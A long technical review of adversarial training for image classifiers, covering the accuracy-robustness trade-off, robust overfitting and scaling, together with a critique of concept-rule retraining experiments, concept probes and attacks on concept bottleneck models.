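A simple linear classifier shows why making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by 0.01, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. A faint pattern that brightens every pixel by 0.02 adds 0.2 to the total, which helps classify clean images. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.031 can subtract 0.31, which more than cancels the pattern's effect. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore patterns this faint, so it misclassifies some clean images that only the faint pattern would have decided.

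Bunzel measured the loss in clean accuracy by comparing adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The mean gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Only two of the matched models beat their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

The true drop in accuracy may be larger than these averages. In about half of the comparisons, the baseline has a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, and it is sometimes a smaller network. Some of the ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe. Many of the robust models also had extra training data that their baselines didn't.

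However, the averages include many old models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy on clean images. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.1 points below the undefended network on RobustBench. But that undefended network is a modest baseline. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, making about one-twelfth as many errors on clean images as the robust network.

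In principle, developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds the loss on the clean image to β times a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Raising β should increase robustness and lower clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed close to 71% throughout.

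### Compute

Every step of adversarial training includes a full attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one. The factor is below eleven because each attack step computes gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights, and so takes less compute than a normal training step. Large images require even more compute, and one response is to shorten the attack. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, were trained against three-step PGD.

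The extra data further increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, to classify tiny pictures into ten classes. Wu and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 passes on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, that would take about 43 hours if one pass covers 50,000 images.

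### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse on new images when they train for longer, which rarely happens with ordinary networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked accuracy on PGD-attacked test images throughout training. Accuracy peaked soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which scales the size of the weight updates, and then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

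| Data | ε | Peak robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is to stop training at the point where robust accuracy on a separate set of attacked images is highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, whose published advantage had also depended on stopping early. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images, but found nothing that reliably beat early stopping. Their peak figures are slightly inflated because they used the test images to choose the stopping point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduced the same rise and fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-18.

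Large amounts of generated data seem to reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early and tested the last version of each network. The older result is more relevant to someone who retrains on a few thousand stored examples. Further training can improve performance on those examples while robustness to new attacks gets worse.

### Changes outside the training attack

The min-max objective covers only the changes that the attacker may make during training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks well up to ε = 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that a network can also overfit to the attack that produced its training examples, which is why researchers test with a mixture of attacks.

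Adversarially trained networks can handle natural changes to an image worse than ordinary networks do. In the guide to the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, which is quite different from making small independent changes to each pixel.

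Fog is a bad case for adversarial training, but Croce and colleagues add that the training helps on average across the simulated corruptions in the same collection, CIFAR-10-C. Still, a developer worried about signs in bad weather can't infer much from robust accuracy at 8/255 and would have to test on fog.

### Does scale remove the problem?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen with larger networks and more data, so perhaps enough of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfectly realistic generated images, it reduces to

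L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink towards 0 as the network and the data grow. E remains, however large both become. Converted into accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255, it puts the ceiling near 90%.

At ordinary scales, the formula accurately predicted losses for two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also indicated that earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, then beat it by about a point. Predictions for far larger scales are much less certain. The team estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰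 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. This is up to a billion times the compute of their best network, well beyond anything they measured. The estimate also assumes their type of network and training method, and a better method could change the curve.

The later result from Wu and colleagues is also consistent with slow gains, though they used a different architecture. Their larger model, trained with five times as many passes, took about 16 times the compute of their base model, judging by their reported training speeds. Robust accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.0%.

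Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy comes from the test images. Three members of the team led by Bartoldson tried to classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network had got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some of them, the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimate of human accuracy to 96.5% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

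The three judges were a small sample and, as members of the research team, had a stake in the result. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so the match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. But invalid images are a real problem for any defence, and larger limits make it worse. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. No training can teach a network to recognise what such an image originally showed. At 0.3, the attacker can still do this to any image whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, as they may in a photograph of a road sign taken in dull light.

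## Does retraining on rule-breaking inputs help?

Retraining on rule-breaking inputs greatly improves some networks, but retraining on ordinary PGD examples improves them almost as much. Dankworth and Schwalbe had hoped for a clearer advantage because they reasoned that a network that generalises well has already learned most of the rules people would write down. Its remaining breaches should be few but meaningful, so retraining on each one should improve the network more than retraining on an ordinary adversarial example. The 2026 experiments by Dankworth and colleagues test this idea directly, but they lack some comparisons that could confirm it.

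### The retraining experiment

Dankworth and colleagues trained five architectures on three datasets: MNIST, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), and a version of GTSRB with a deliberate shortcut. They then attacked each trained network, mixed the attacked images with an equal number of clean ones, and continued training on the mixture. They did this separately for three attacks:

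- PGD lowers the network's confidence in the correct class.
- ConPAtt lowers rule compliance.
- A reversed ConPAtt raises rule compliance.

The reversed attack, which alters images to satisfy the rules, is a control. If retraining helps because the images break the rules, retraining on images from the reversed attack should not help.

The rules determine only which images enter the mixture. The training loss compares the predicted class with the label, as in ordinary training, and the probes stay fixed. Suppose a ConPAtt makes the probes detect an octagon on a round sign, but the network still classifies the sign correctly. The image breaks a rule, but its loss is already low, so retraining on it does little to change how the network represents octagons. This kind of retraining can correct wrong concept readings only as a side effect of training the network to predict the right class.

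The F1 scores below appear to equal accuracy. For every network and dataset, the F1 score on PGD examples before retraining and the share of misclassified images add up to 1. This happens when each image has one label and F1 pools the predictions for all classes. The scores can therefore be compared with accuracies from other work on adversarial training.

### Scores on clean images

The table gives F1 on unaltered images, before retraining and after retraining on each kind of attack.

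| Data | Network | Before | PGD | ConPAtt | Reversed ConPAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | M3 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| MNIST | ResNet-8 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.913 | 0.853 |
| MNIST | ViT | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| GTSRB | LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| GTSRB | M3 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
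| GTSRB | ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.930 |

Most scores rise after retraining, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. This is probably because the original networks had not finished learning. VGG-16 improves on GTSRB from 0.880 to between 0.990 and 0.992, whichever attack supplied the images, so the extra training itself may account for the gain. Giving each network the same amount of extra training on clean images alone would be a simple control, but Dankworth and colleagues don't report one, so their results can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of more training.

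ConPAtt matches or slightly beats PGD for every network on GTSRB, with an advantage of at most 0.02. ConPAtt changes the predicted class less often than PGD, so it may be a milder attack, and training on milder attacks tends to preserve more clean accuracy and produce less robustness. This could explain the advantage without any effect from concepts. Retraining on PGD examples with a smaller perturbation limit would test this explanation.

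The reversed attack complicates that explanation. After reversed retraining, LeNet-5 scores 0.964 on clean GTSRB images, lower than it scored originally or after PGD retraining. It is also less robust to PGD examples than the PGD-retrained network. Dankworth and colleagues take the reversed attack's generally lower scores as evidence that ConPAtt offers more than training on altered images. But averaged over the five GTSRB networks, ConPAtt scores 0.965 and both PGD and reversed ConPAtt score 0.959, so the direction of the rule attack may matter, but by less than a percentage point.

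VGG-16 on MNIST is the exception. Its average falls to 0.913 after ConPAtt retraining, with a standard deviation of 0.253, because some runs failed to converge. The preprint's table describes five runs, but five scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.2. The figures fit fifteen runs (perhaps five networks with three sets of probes each) if one run failed and was counted as 0. The other fourteen would then average about 0.978, slightly below PGD's 0.986. The figures for the reversed attack similarly fit two failures in fifteen runs. PGD retraining had no such failures, so retraining on rule attacks may be less stable for this architecture.

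Dankworth and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison with FGSM and with VMI-FGSM, an iterative method designed to make attacks work across different networks, and found a similar pattern. For four of the five networks, aiming the attack at the rules gave clean scores 0.001 to 0.008 higher than aiming it at the class. VGG-16 again did worse, scoring 0.847 with FGSM aimed at the rules and 0.986 with ordinary FGSM.

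### Removing a shortcut

The shortcut experiment tests the strongest claim for ConPAtt, that it corrects a network that has learned the wrong feature. The networks trained on 64 × 64 pixel images of the signs, each with a coloured 5 × 5 pixel patch at a fixed position on the left side. Each class had a different patch colour.

| Network trained with the patch | Before | PGD | ConPAtt | Reversed ConPAtt |
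|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| ViT | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

The test images almost certainly lack the patch. The preprint describes them only as "original data", but if they contained the patch in the right colour, a network that relied on it would score close to 1, and ViT scores 0.132. M3 scores 0.989 before any retraining, so it apparently never depended on the patch, and only the other four networks can be used to test whether retraining removes a shortcut.

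For those four, every kind of retraining works. Retraining with PGD improves ViT by 0.794 and with ConPAtt by 0.807, so PGD achieves about 98% of that improvement without attacking the concept rules. The reversed attack does almost exactly as well as PGD, even though its images are supposed to satisfy the rules.

Dankworth and colleagues call ConPAtt's advantage on the larger networks significant, but they don't report a statistical test. A rough t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs, supports the claim only for ViT. For ResNet-8, the advantage of 0.020 is less than half the standard deviation of either method. For VGG-16, the advantage is 0.005, while the standard deviation under PGD is 0.010. These conclusions hold for both five runs and fifteen. Pairing the runs that start from the same trained network might make the test more sensitive,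 but this would require the individual scores.

The value of the attacks also depends on whether the clean half of the retraining mixture carried the patch, which the preprint doesn't specify. If those images had no patch, the shortcut was useless on thousands of ordinary signs, and training on them would push the network towards using the sign even without adversarial examples. It would then be unsurprising that ViT recovers completely after ConPAtt retraining, reaching 0.939 whether or not it originally learned the shortcut.

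If the clean half did carry the patch, the attacks could still have made the patch unreliable. A colour consists of three values between 0 and 1, so all colours fit in a cube with sides of length 1, which can be divided into eight smaller cubes with sides of 0.5. Every colour in a small cube is within 0.25 of its centre on each channel, so an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can turn all of them into the same colour. GTSRB has 43 classes, so at least six of them must have colours in the same small cube, and an attacker can make their patches identical. A network trained on such images has to use the sign itself to tell those classes apart.

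This mechanism doesn't involve concepts, which may be why PGD works so well. It also suggests that a small, fragile patch is an easy shortcut to remove. A real shortcut might be a background or camera angle that spans the image and survives changes of 0.3 per pixel. Dankworth and colleagues acknowledge that PGD removes some of the reliance on small patches, and leave open whether ConPAtt would have a larger advantage with more realistic biases.

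### Scores on PGD examples

ConPAtt retraining also improves performance on PGD examples, which the network did not see during that retraining. The table gives the results for GTSRB.

| Network | Before | PGD | ConPAtt | Reversed ConPAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
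| ViT | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

PGD retraining scores higher than ConPAtt retraining for all five networks here, and for all ten network and dataset combinations on MNIST and the shortcut data. The gap ranges from 0.003 for ResNet-8 on GTSRB to 0.209 for ViT on the shortcut data. Some gap is expected, because PGD retraining uses the same kind of attack as the test. Dankworth and colleagues claim only that ConPAtt is "mostly competitive", but it isn't competitive for ViT and M3 on traffic signs.

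The reversed attack again weakens the case for retraining on rule-breaking inputs, since it does as well as ConPAtt for LeNet-5 and better for M3. But it is an imperfect control because it also pushes the network towards misclassification. The simplest way to satisfy all eight traffic-sign rules is for the probes to detect nothing and the network to predict a class that the rules don't mention. Accordingly, the reversed attack caused between 86.5% and 100% misclassification on the original GTSRB networks, similar to PGD.

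#### Were the attacks recomputed?

A high score in this table shows robustness only if the attacker computed the test images against the retrained network. Images computed against the original network would miss any new weaknesses, just as training on a fixed batch would.

The preprint doesn't state which method it used, but the scores are hard to reconcile with a strong new attack. On MNIST, LeNet-5, M3 and ResNet-8 score 0.997 or 0.998 on PGD examples after PGD retraining, matching their scores on clean images to three decimal places. The network that Mądry and colleagues put through full adversarial training lost 5.6 points of accuracy at the same limit under PGD from a single starting point. A simpler retraining procedure is unlikely to have made three small networks practically immune to the same kind of attack.

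The traffic-sign results are also surprisingly high. VGG-16 scores 0.943 on images attacked at a limit of 0.3, while the best CIFAR-10 classifiers reach about 75% at 8/255, a limit almost ten times smaller. Traffic signs are easier to classify than CIFAR-10's photographs, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but real robustness at 0.3 would still be remarkable. The paper also describes testing PGD examples "across differently retrained models", which suggests that the attacked images were reused. If they were, the table measures how well each network handles attacks on its predecessor.

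#### Could the attack use the full limit?

The attack may also have been too weak to explore a limit of 0.3. Dankworth and colleagues set the limit, ε, to 0.3 and otherwise kept the default parameters of a library they call "torchattack". The source code of torchattacks, a Python library with almost the same name, sets PGD to take ten steps of 2/255 by default, which suits its default limit of 8/255. With a limit of 0.3, ten steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 20/255, or about 0.078.

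The attack can still produce large changes because it first shifts each pixel by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, but this shift is as likely to help the network as to harm it. If making a pixel 0.3 brighter would do the most damage and the random shift makes it 0.2 darker, the pixel is still at least 0.12 darker than the original after ten steps. If the gradient always points in the same direction, the average harmful change is only about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the 0.3 limit. Crossing the full range would take 77 steps of this size.

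Such an attack is mostly random noise with a small adversarial component. It can easily defeat an undefended network, but withstanding it doesn't demonstrate robustness at 0.3. High scores would then be less surprising, even against newly computed attacks. Using such an attack would also change the shortcut experiment, because random shifts largely cancel out across a patch's 25 pixels and leave its average colour nearly unchanged.

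It is uncertain whether this problem affected the experiments. A separate library on PyPI, *torchattack*, has the exact name given in the preprint. It includes all the attacks Dankworth and Schwalbe had planned to use, among them PGD, FGSM and VMI-FGSM, so it is the more likely choice. Its default step size may be different. They could resolve the question by publishing the number and size of the steps, along with each retrained network's scores under a longer attack.

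### Resistance to rule attacks

One might expect ConPAtt retraining to work best against its own kind of attack. Dankworth and colleagues measured rule compliance on rule-breaking examples before and after retraining, with the following results for GTSRB.

| Network | Before | After PGD retraining | After ConPAtt retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.212 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| M3 | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
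| ResNet-8 | 0.606 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| VGG-16 | 0.879 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| ViT | 0.272 | 0.653 | 0.563 |

PGD and ConPAtt retraining differ by no more than 0.003 for four of the networks, and PGD does better on ViT by 0.09. Results on the shortcut data are similar, with PGD ahead by 0.037 on LeNet-5 and 0.030 on ViT. So PGD retraining is better against PGD examples, but ConPAtt retraining is no better than PGD retraining for compliance on rule-breaking examples. The preprint doesn't report how often PGD-retrained networks misclassify rule-breaking examples, so the comparison is incomplete.

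The class-only loss is a plausible explanation. Both methods train the network to give the right class despite large changes to the pixels, and neither rewards correct concept readings. Any improvement in the readings would come from more stable hidden layers, which training on either attack could produce.

These compliance figures may be misleading. VGG-16's compliance is 0.956 after either method, about the level expected if its probes detected nothing. The probes stay fixed while the network changes, so part of the apparent recovery may come from probes that no longer work.

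On clean MNIST images, retraining lowers compliance for all five networks. After ConPAtt retraining, compliance falls from 0.958 to 0.907 for ViT and from 0.985 to 0.899 for VGG-16, and the falls after PGD retraining are almost the same. On clean GTSRB images, it rises clearly only for VGG-16. Dankworth and Schwalbe had hypothesised that training on rule-breaking inputs could improve both robustness and logical compliance. The measurements don't support the hypothesised improvement in compliance, though damaged probes could be hiding one.

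### Vulnerable program code

Dankworth and colleagues also retrained their language model that judges whether C functions contain a security flaw. The functions came from Devign, a collection of functions from large open-source projects, each labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". The researchers trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

Under the concept rule, a function is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and at least one of four warning signs: a risky size calculation, a missing bounds check, an unchecked return value, or an unchecked memory allocation. A parser labels the concepts in each function, and linear probes learn to predict those labels from the model's hidden layers. Given one function with a concept and one without it, the probes score the function with the concept higher 92% to 95% of the time.

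The researchers built two retraining sets from the edited functions. The standard set contained functions whose edits had flipped the model's answer, and the ConPAtt set contained those whose edits had flipped the truth value of the rule. The standard set was about ten times as large, so they randomly reduced it to the size of the ConPAtt set, which is a sensible way to test whether the model learns more from each rule-breaking example. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it on unaltered functions.

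| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.514 | 0.569 |
| Standard adversarial examples | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.407 | 0.423 |
| ConPAtt examples | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.551 | 0.587 |

F1 combines precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, and recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the model reports. ConPAtt training raises F1 by 0.018, but the standard deviation across five runs is 0.040 to 0.046, and accuracy changes by only 0.001, so the model performs about as well as before. Standard adversarial training has a larger effect, making the model much worse.

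The way the researchers selected the examples may explain the damage. Every function in the standard set flips the model's answer. When an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, the label is the opposite of the model's current answer, so training on many such cases teaches the model to reverse its answers. The image experiments balanced attacked images with clean ones, but here the researchers fine-tuned on adversarial examples alone, so nothing in the training data counteracted this. Recall after standard training has a standard deviation of 0.284, which suggests that some runs moved towards answering "safe" far too often.

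The model may already judge many functions in the ConPAtt set correctly, since an edit can flip the rule without changing the model's answer. Further training on such functions would do little harm, and the ConPAtt set would then be better mainly because it resembles ordinary data. Fine-tuning on randomly edited functions, without selecting for any flip, would show whether the rule contributes anything. Mixing clean functions into both sets would show whether standard adversarial training still causes damage under the protocol used for images.

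The test also doesn't measure robustness. All the scores come from unaltered functions, so we can't tell from them whether ConPAtt training makes the model harder to fool by renaming a variable or inserting dead code. The starting model is also weak. It is right 65% of the time, but always answering "safe" would be right about 54% of the time, since about 46% of the test functions are vulnerable by a rough calculation from the model's scores.

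### Building concepts and rules into training

A developer who knows the rules in advance can train them into a network directly. One method, semantic loss, treats each of the network's outputs as a probability and calculates the chance that a rule holds. It then adds the negative logarithm of that chance to the usual training loss, so the penalty is larger when the rule is less likely to hold.

For the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", this chance equals the truth value under the product t-norm if the three outputs are independent. That value was 0.496 in the earlier example, so the penalty is −ln(0.496), or about 0.70. If the confidence in "stop sign" rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.07.

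Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy truth values more generally. A neural network supplies the truth value of each basic statement, such as "this sign is red", and fuzzy logic combines them into the truth value of a complete rule. Training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible across the data. Unlike the retraining by Dankworth and colleagues, both methods penalise rule violations directly, so they can correct a wrong concept prediction even when the predicted class is right.

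Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that these methods need the concepts to be direct outputs of the network. Adding such outputs during training may require a lot of labelled data and tuning, and developers may not know which concepts matter until the network is in use. Concept probes avoid both problems because researchers can attach them later, using comparatively few examples. Researchers could also train a separate network for each concept, but those networks' outputs reveal little about what the classifier has learned.

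Other designs make the classification depend on predicted concepts, which attached probes don't do. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the class from that list. A part-based model locates the parts of an object, such as a bird's beak and wings, before it classifies the whole. In both designs, an attacker who wants to change the class usually has to change the predicted concepts or parts as well, but neither design protects those predictions from attack.

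Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks also don't search for rule-breaking inputs. In their basic form, they enforce rules on the training images, while a ConPAtt searches the altered images around them for violations. A developer could combine the two by attacking a rule and then penalising the violation on the attacked image. Dankworth and colleagues didn't test this combination. It would directly train the network to correct its concept readings, but it could also train it to stop detecting the concepts in a rule's premise, as happened in the coloured-shapes experiment by He and colleagues. Concept labels on the attacked images would counter that effect, since the network would then be penalised for missing a concept such as an octagon as well as for breaking the rule.

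## How reliable are the concept readings, and does retraining damage them?

Concept probes read colours and shapes accurately on unaltered images, but they read most symbols poorly. An attacker can alter the readings with small pixel changes, and retraining can ruin them because it changes the network while the probes stay fixed. Adversarial retraining and runtime monitoring both depend on these readings. A search for rule-breaking images finds the wrong images if the probes are wrong, and a runtime monitor can't check a rule about octagons without a working octagon probe.

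### Accuracy on unaltered images

Dankworth and colleagues tested their probes on artificial images held out from the training set. The table gives F1 scores before any retraining, averaged over the concepts in each group. The stroke concepts for digits are line, curve, semicircle, circle, right angle and crossing.

| Network | Sign colours | Sign shapes | Sign symbols | Digit strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
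| LeNet-5 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.456 | 0.765 |
| M3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.911 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.448 | 0.885 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.948 |
| ViT | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.223 | 0.746 |

The weak symbol probes matter because six of the eight traffic-sign rules need a symbol. Under the minimum t-norm, the truth value of "red and octagonal and STOP" is the lowest of its three readings, so an excellent probe for "red" can't make up for a poor one for "STOP". The no-entry rule needs only colour and shape, but it conflicts with the speed-limit rules. The only rule with accurate probes and no conflict is that a sign means "give way" if and only if it is an inverted triangle, white with a red border.

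A probe can find most instances of a symbol and still have a low F1 score because of false alarms. Suppose 25 of 1,000 signs show a "50", and the probe detects it on 90% of those signs but also on 10% of the others. Only about 22 of its 120 detections are then correct, and its F1 is 0.31. The training method encourages such false alarms because it gives the few images with a symbol as much total weight as all the images without it. This may be why the probes on LeNet-5 detected several symbols on the same sign under attack. Some symbols also appear on as few as 15 of the 7,227 artificial signs, which leaves about nine images for training.

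The artificial signs mix shapes, colours and symbols freely, so a probe for octagons can't succeed by detecting the word STOP. But the scores apply to artificial images, and a probe with an F1 near 1 on generated octagons against random backgrounds may do worse on a dirty sign photographed at dusk. Dankworth and colleagues mixed some original task images into the training data to narrow this gap, but they don't report the probes' accuracy on photographs.

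The digit probes have a similar gap because they were trained on drawings of separate strokes (1,500 per concept), not whole digits. "Crossing" is the hardest stroke for the weaker networks, with an F1 of 0.540 on LeNet-5 and 0.539 on ViT, compared with 0.913 on VGG-16.

### A readable concept may go unused

A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. In the vision transformer trained with a coloured patch for each class, the probes for the sign's colour and shape score 1.000 and 0.999. But the network relied on the patch instead, and its class F1 is only 0.132 on signs without it.

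Even more surprisingly, symbols were easier to read in two networks that had less need for them. The symbol probes scored 0.444 on the transformer that learned the shortcut and 0.223 on the one with normal training. For VGG-16, the scores were 0.857 and 0.653. LeNet-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.170 after shortcut training and 0.456 after normal training, so neither high nor low readability is a good guide to whether a network uses the symbols.

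Colour is an especially weak test because it is already in the pixels, and even an untrained layer may pass it on in a form a linear probe can read. Fitting the same probes to an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from training. A researcher could test whether the network uses "red" by shifting the activations in the direction that lowers the "red" reading and checking whether confidence in "stop sign" falls. Dankworth and colleagues report neither test, though they warn that high rule compliance doesn't show that a network uses the rules.

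### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied attacks on concepts mostly in concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from their predicted concepts alone. This design might keep concepts and class consistent, since a changed concept feeds directly into the class.

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can change many of a model's concept predictions without changing the predicted class. An erasure attack removes a concept that the model had detected, an introduction attack adds concepts that it had not, and a confounding attack does both. Each attack takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels, using an objective with one term to change the target concepts and another to preserve the predicted class.

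The tests covered handwritten digits, photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with ten medical concepts. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, where concepts are graded, a change above a set threshold counts as a removal. Joint training fits both parts of the model together, sequential training fits the concept part first and then leaves it fixed, and hybrid training fits the concept part first and then trains the whole model.

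| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The introduction attack also worked on bird images. It added about one new concept for every three the model had originally detected, and the model still detected more than 90% of the original ones.

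These attacks break concept rules directly. If an attacker erases the "octagonal" reading for a stop sign without changing the predicted class, the output violates the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign". A probe attached to an ordinary classifier may be even easier to fool, because the class doesn't depend on the probe's reading. But Sinha and colleagues tested only bottleneck models, so their percentages can't be applied to attached probes.

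The bird labels may contribute to the problem, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels and a model can predict "black wings" by recognising the species and ignoring the wings. The artificial traffic signs avoid this correlation. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training is more vulnerable because it ties concepts more closely to the class. They also blame gaps in the data, since no collection has black-winged birds of every size and shape. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) similarly argues that examples cover the space of concepts even more sparsely than the space of images.

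The changes may have been visible. On bird images, the erasure attack took up to 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could change a pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. This is a third of the limit that Dankworth and colleagues used, but three times the usual limit for small colour photographs. Sinha and colleagues left out images that the model misclassified or whose concept readings were poor, so the results describe attacks on readings that were mostly correct.

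#### Adversarial training with concept labels

Sinha and colleagues tested adversarial training aimed at the concepts as a remedy. At each step, they altered the images to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trained the model to predict the correct concepts on the altered images. The loss also included the usual terms for concepts and classes on clean images. In retraining on ConPAtt examples, by contrast, the loss depends only on the class prediction, so it never corrects a wrong concept reading.

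On birds with hybrid training, the defence reduced successful erasures from 59% to 23%, but it raised class error on clean images from 21% to 28% and concept error from 11% to 18%. Sequential training without the defence had a concept error of 7%, so a developer who mainly wants accurate readings on ordinary images would do better without the defence. On digits, the defence reduced accuracy only slightly. On X-rays, class error rose but concept error fell slightly.

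The 23% figure comes from one family of attacks with a fixed number of steps, so a longer or better search might erase more concepts.

Later work has introduced more kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) studies classifiers that recognise unfamiliar classes from descriptions of their concepts. One of its attacks drops the requirement to keep the predicted class unchanged and pushes the concept predictions as far as possible from their original values. This would be enough for an attacker who only wants to trigger many false alarms in a monitor.

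*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers by running attacks through an image generator. The bottleneck models were more robust to attacks on the generator's latent variables (its internal description of an image) but less robust to attacks on concepts. The paper presents this as a stress test rather than a strict comparison of the two designs.

Bottleneck models have an advantage against someone who tampers with the model itself, but this does not protect them against altered images. *Birds look like cars* (2025) contrasts them with prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. An attacker can replace those examples with misleading ones. A bottleneck model's labelled concepts constrain training more tightly and make hidden manipulation easier to spot.

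### Could an attacker reach the concept layer?

An attack on the concept layer is realistic only if the attacker can produce the required readings by changing the image. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) computes attacks directly on the readings. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that makes two classes tie is the current class's lead divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If "hawk" leads "crane" by 0.8 and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the readings must move by at least 0.4 to produce a tie.

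Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training reward for increasing this distance. The abstract reports that the distance rises from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline, but the results show that these figures come from different settings.

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Reported size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
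| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

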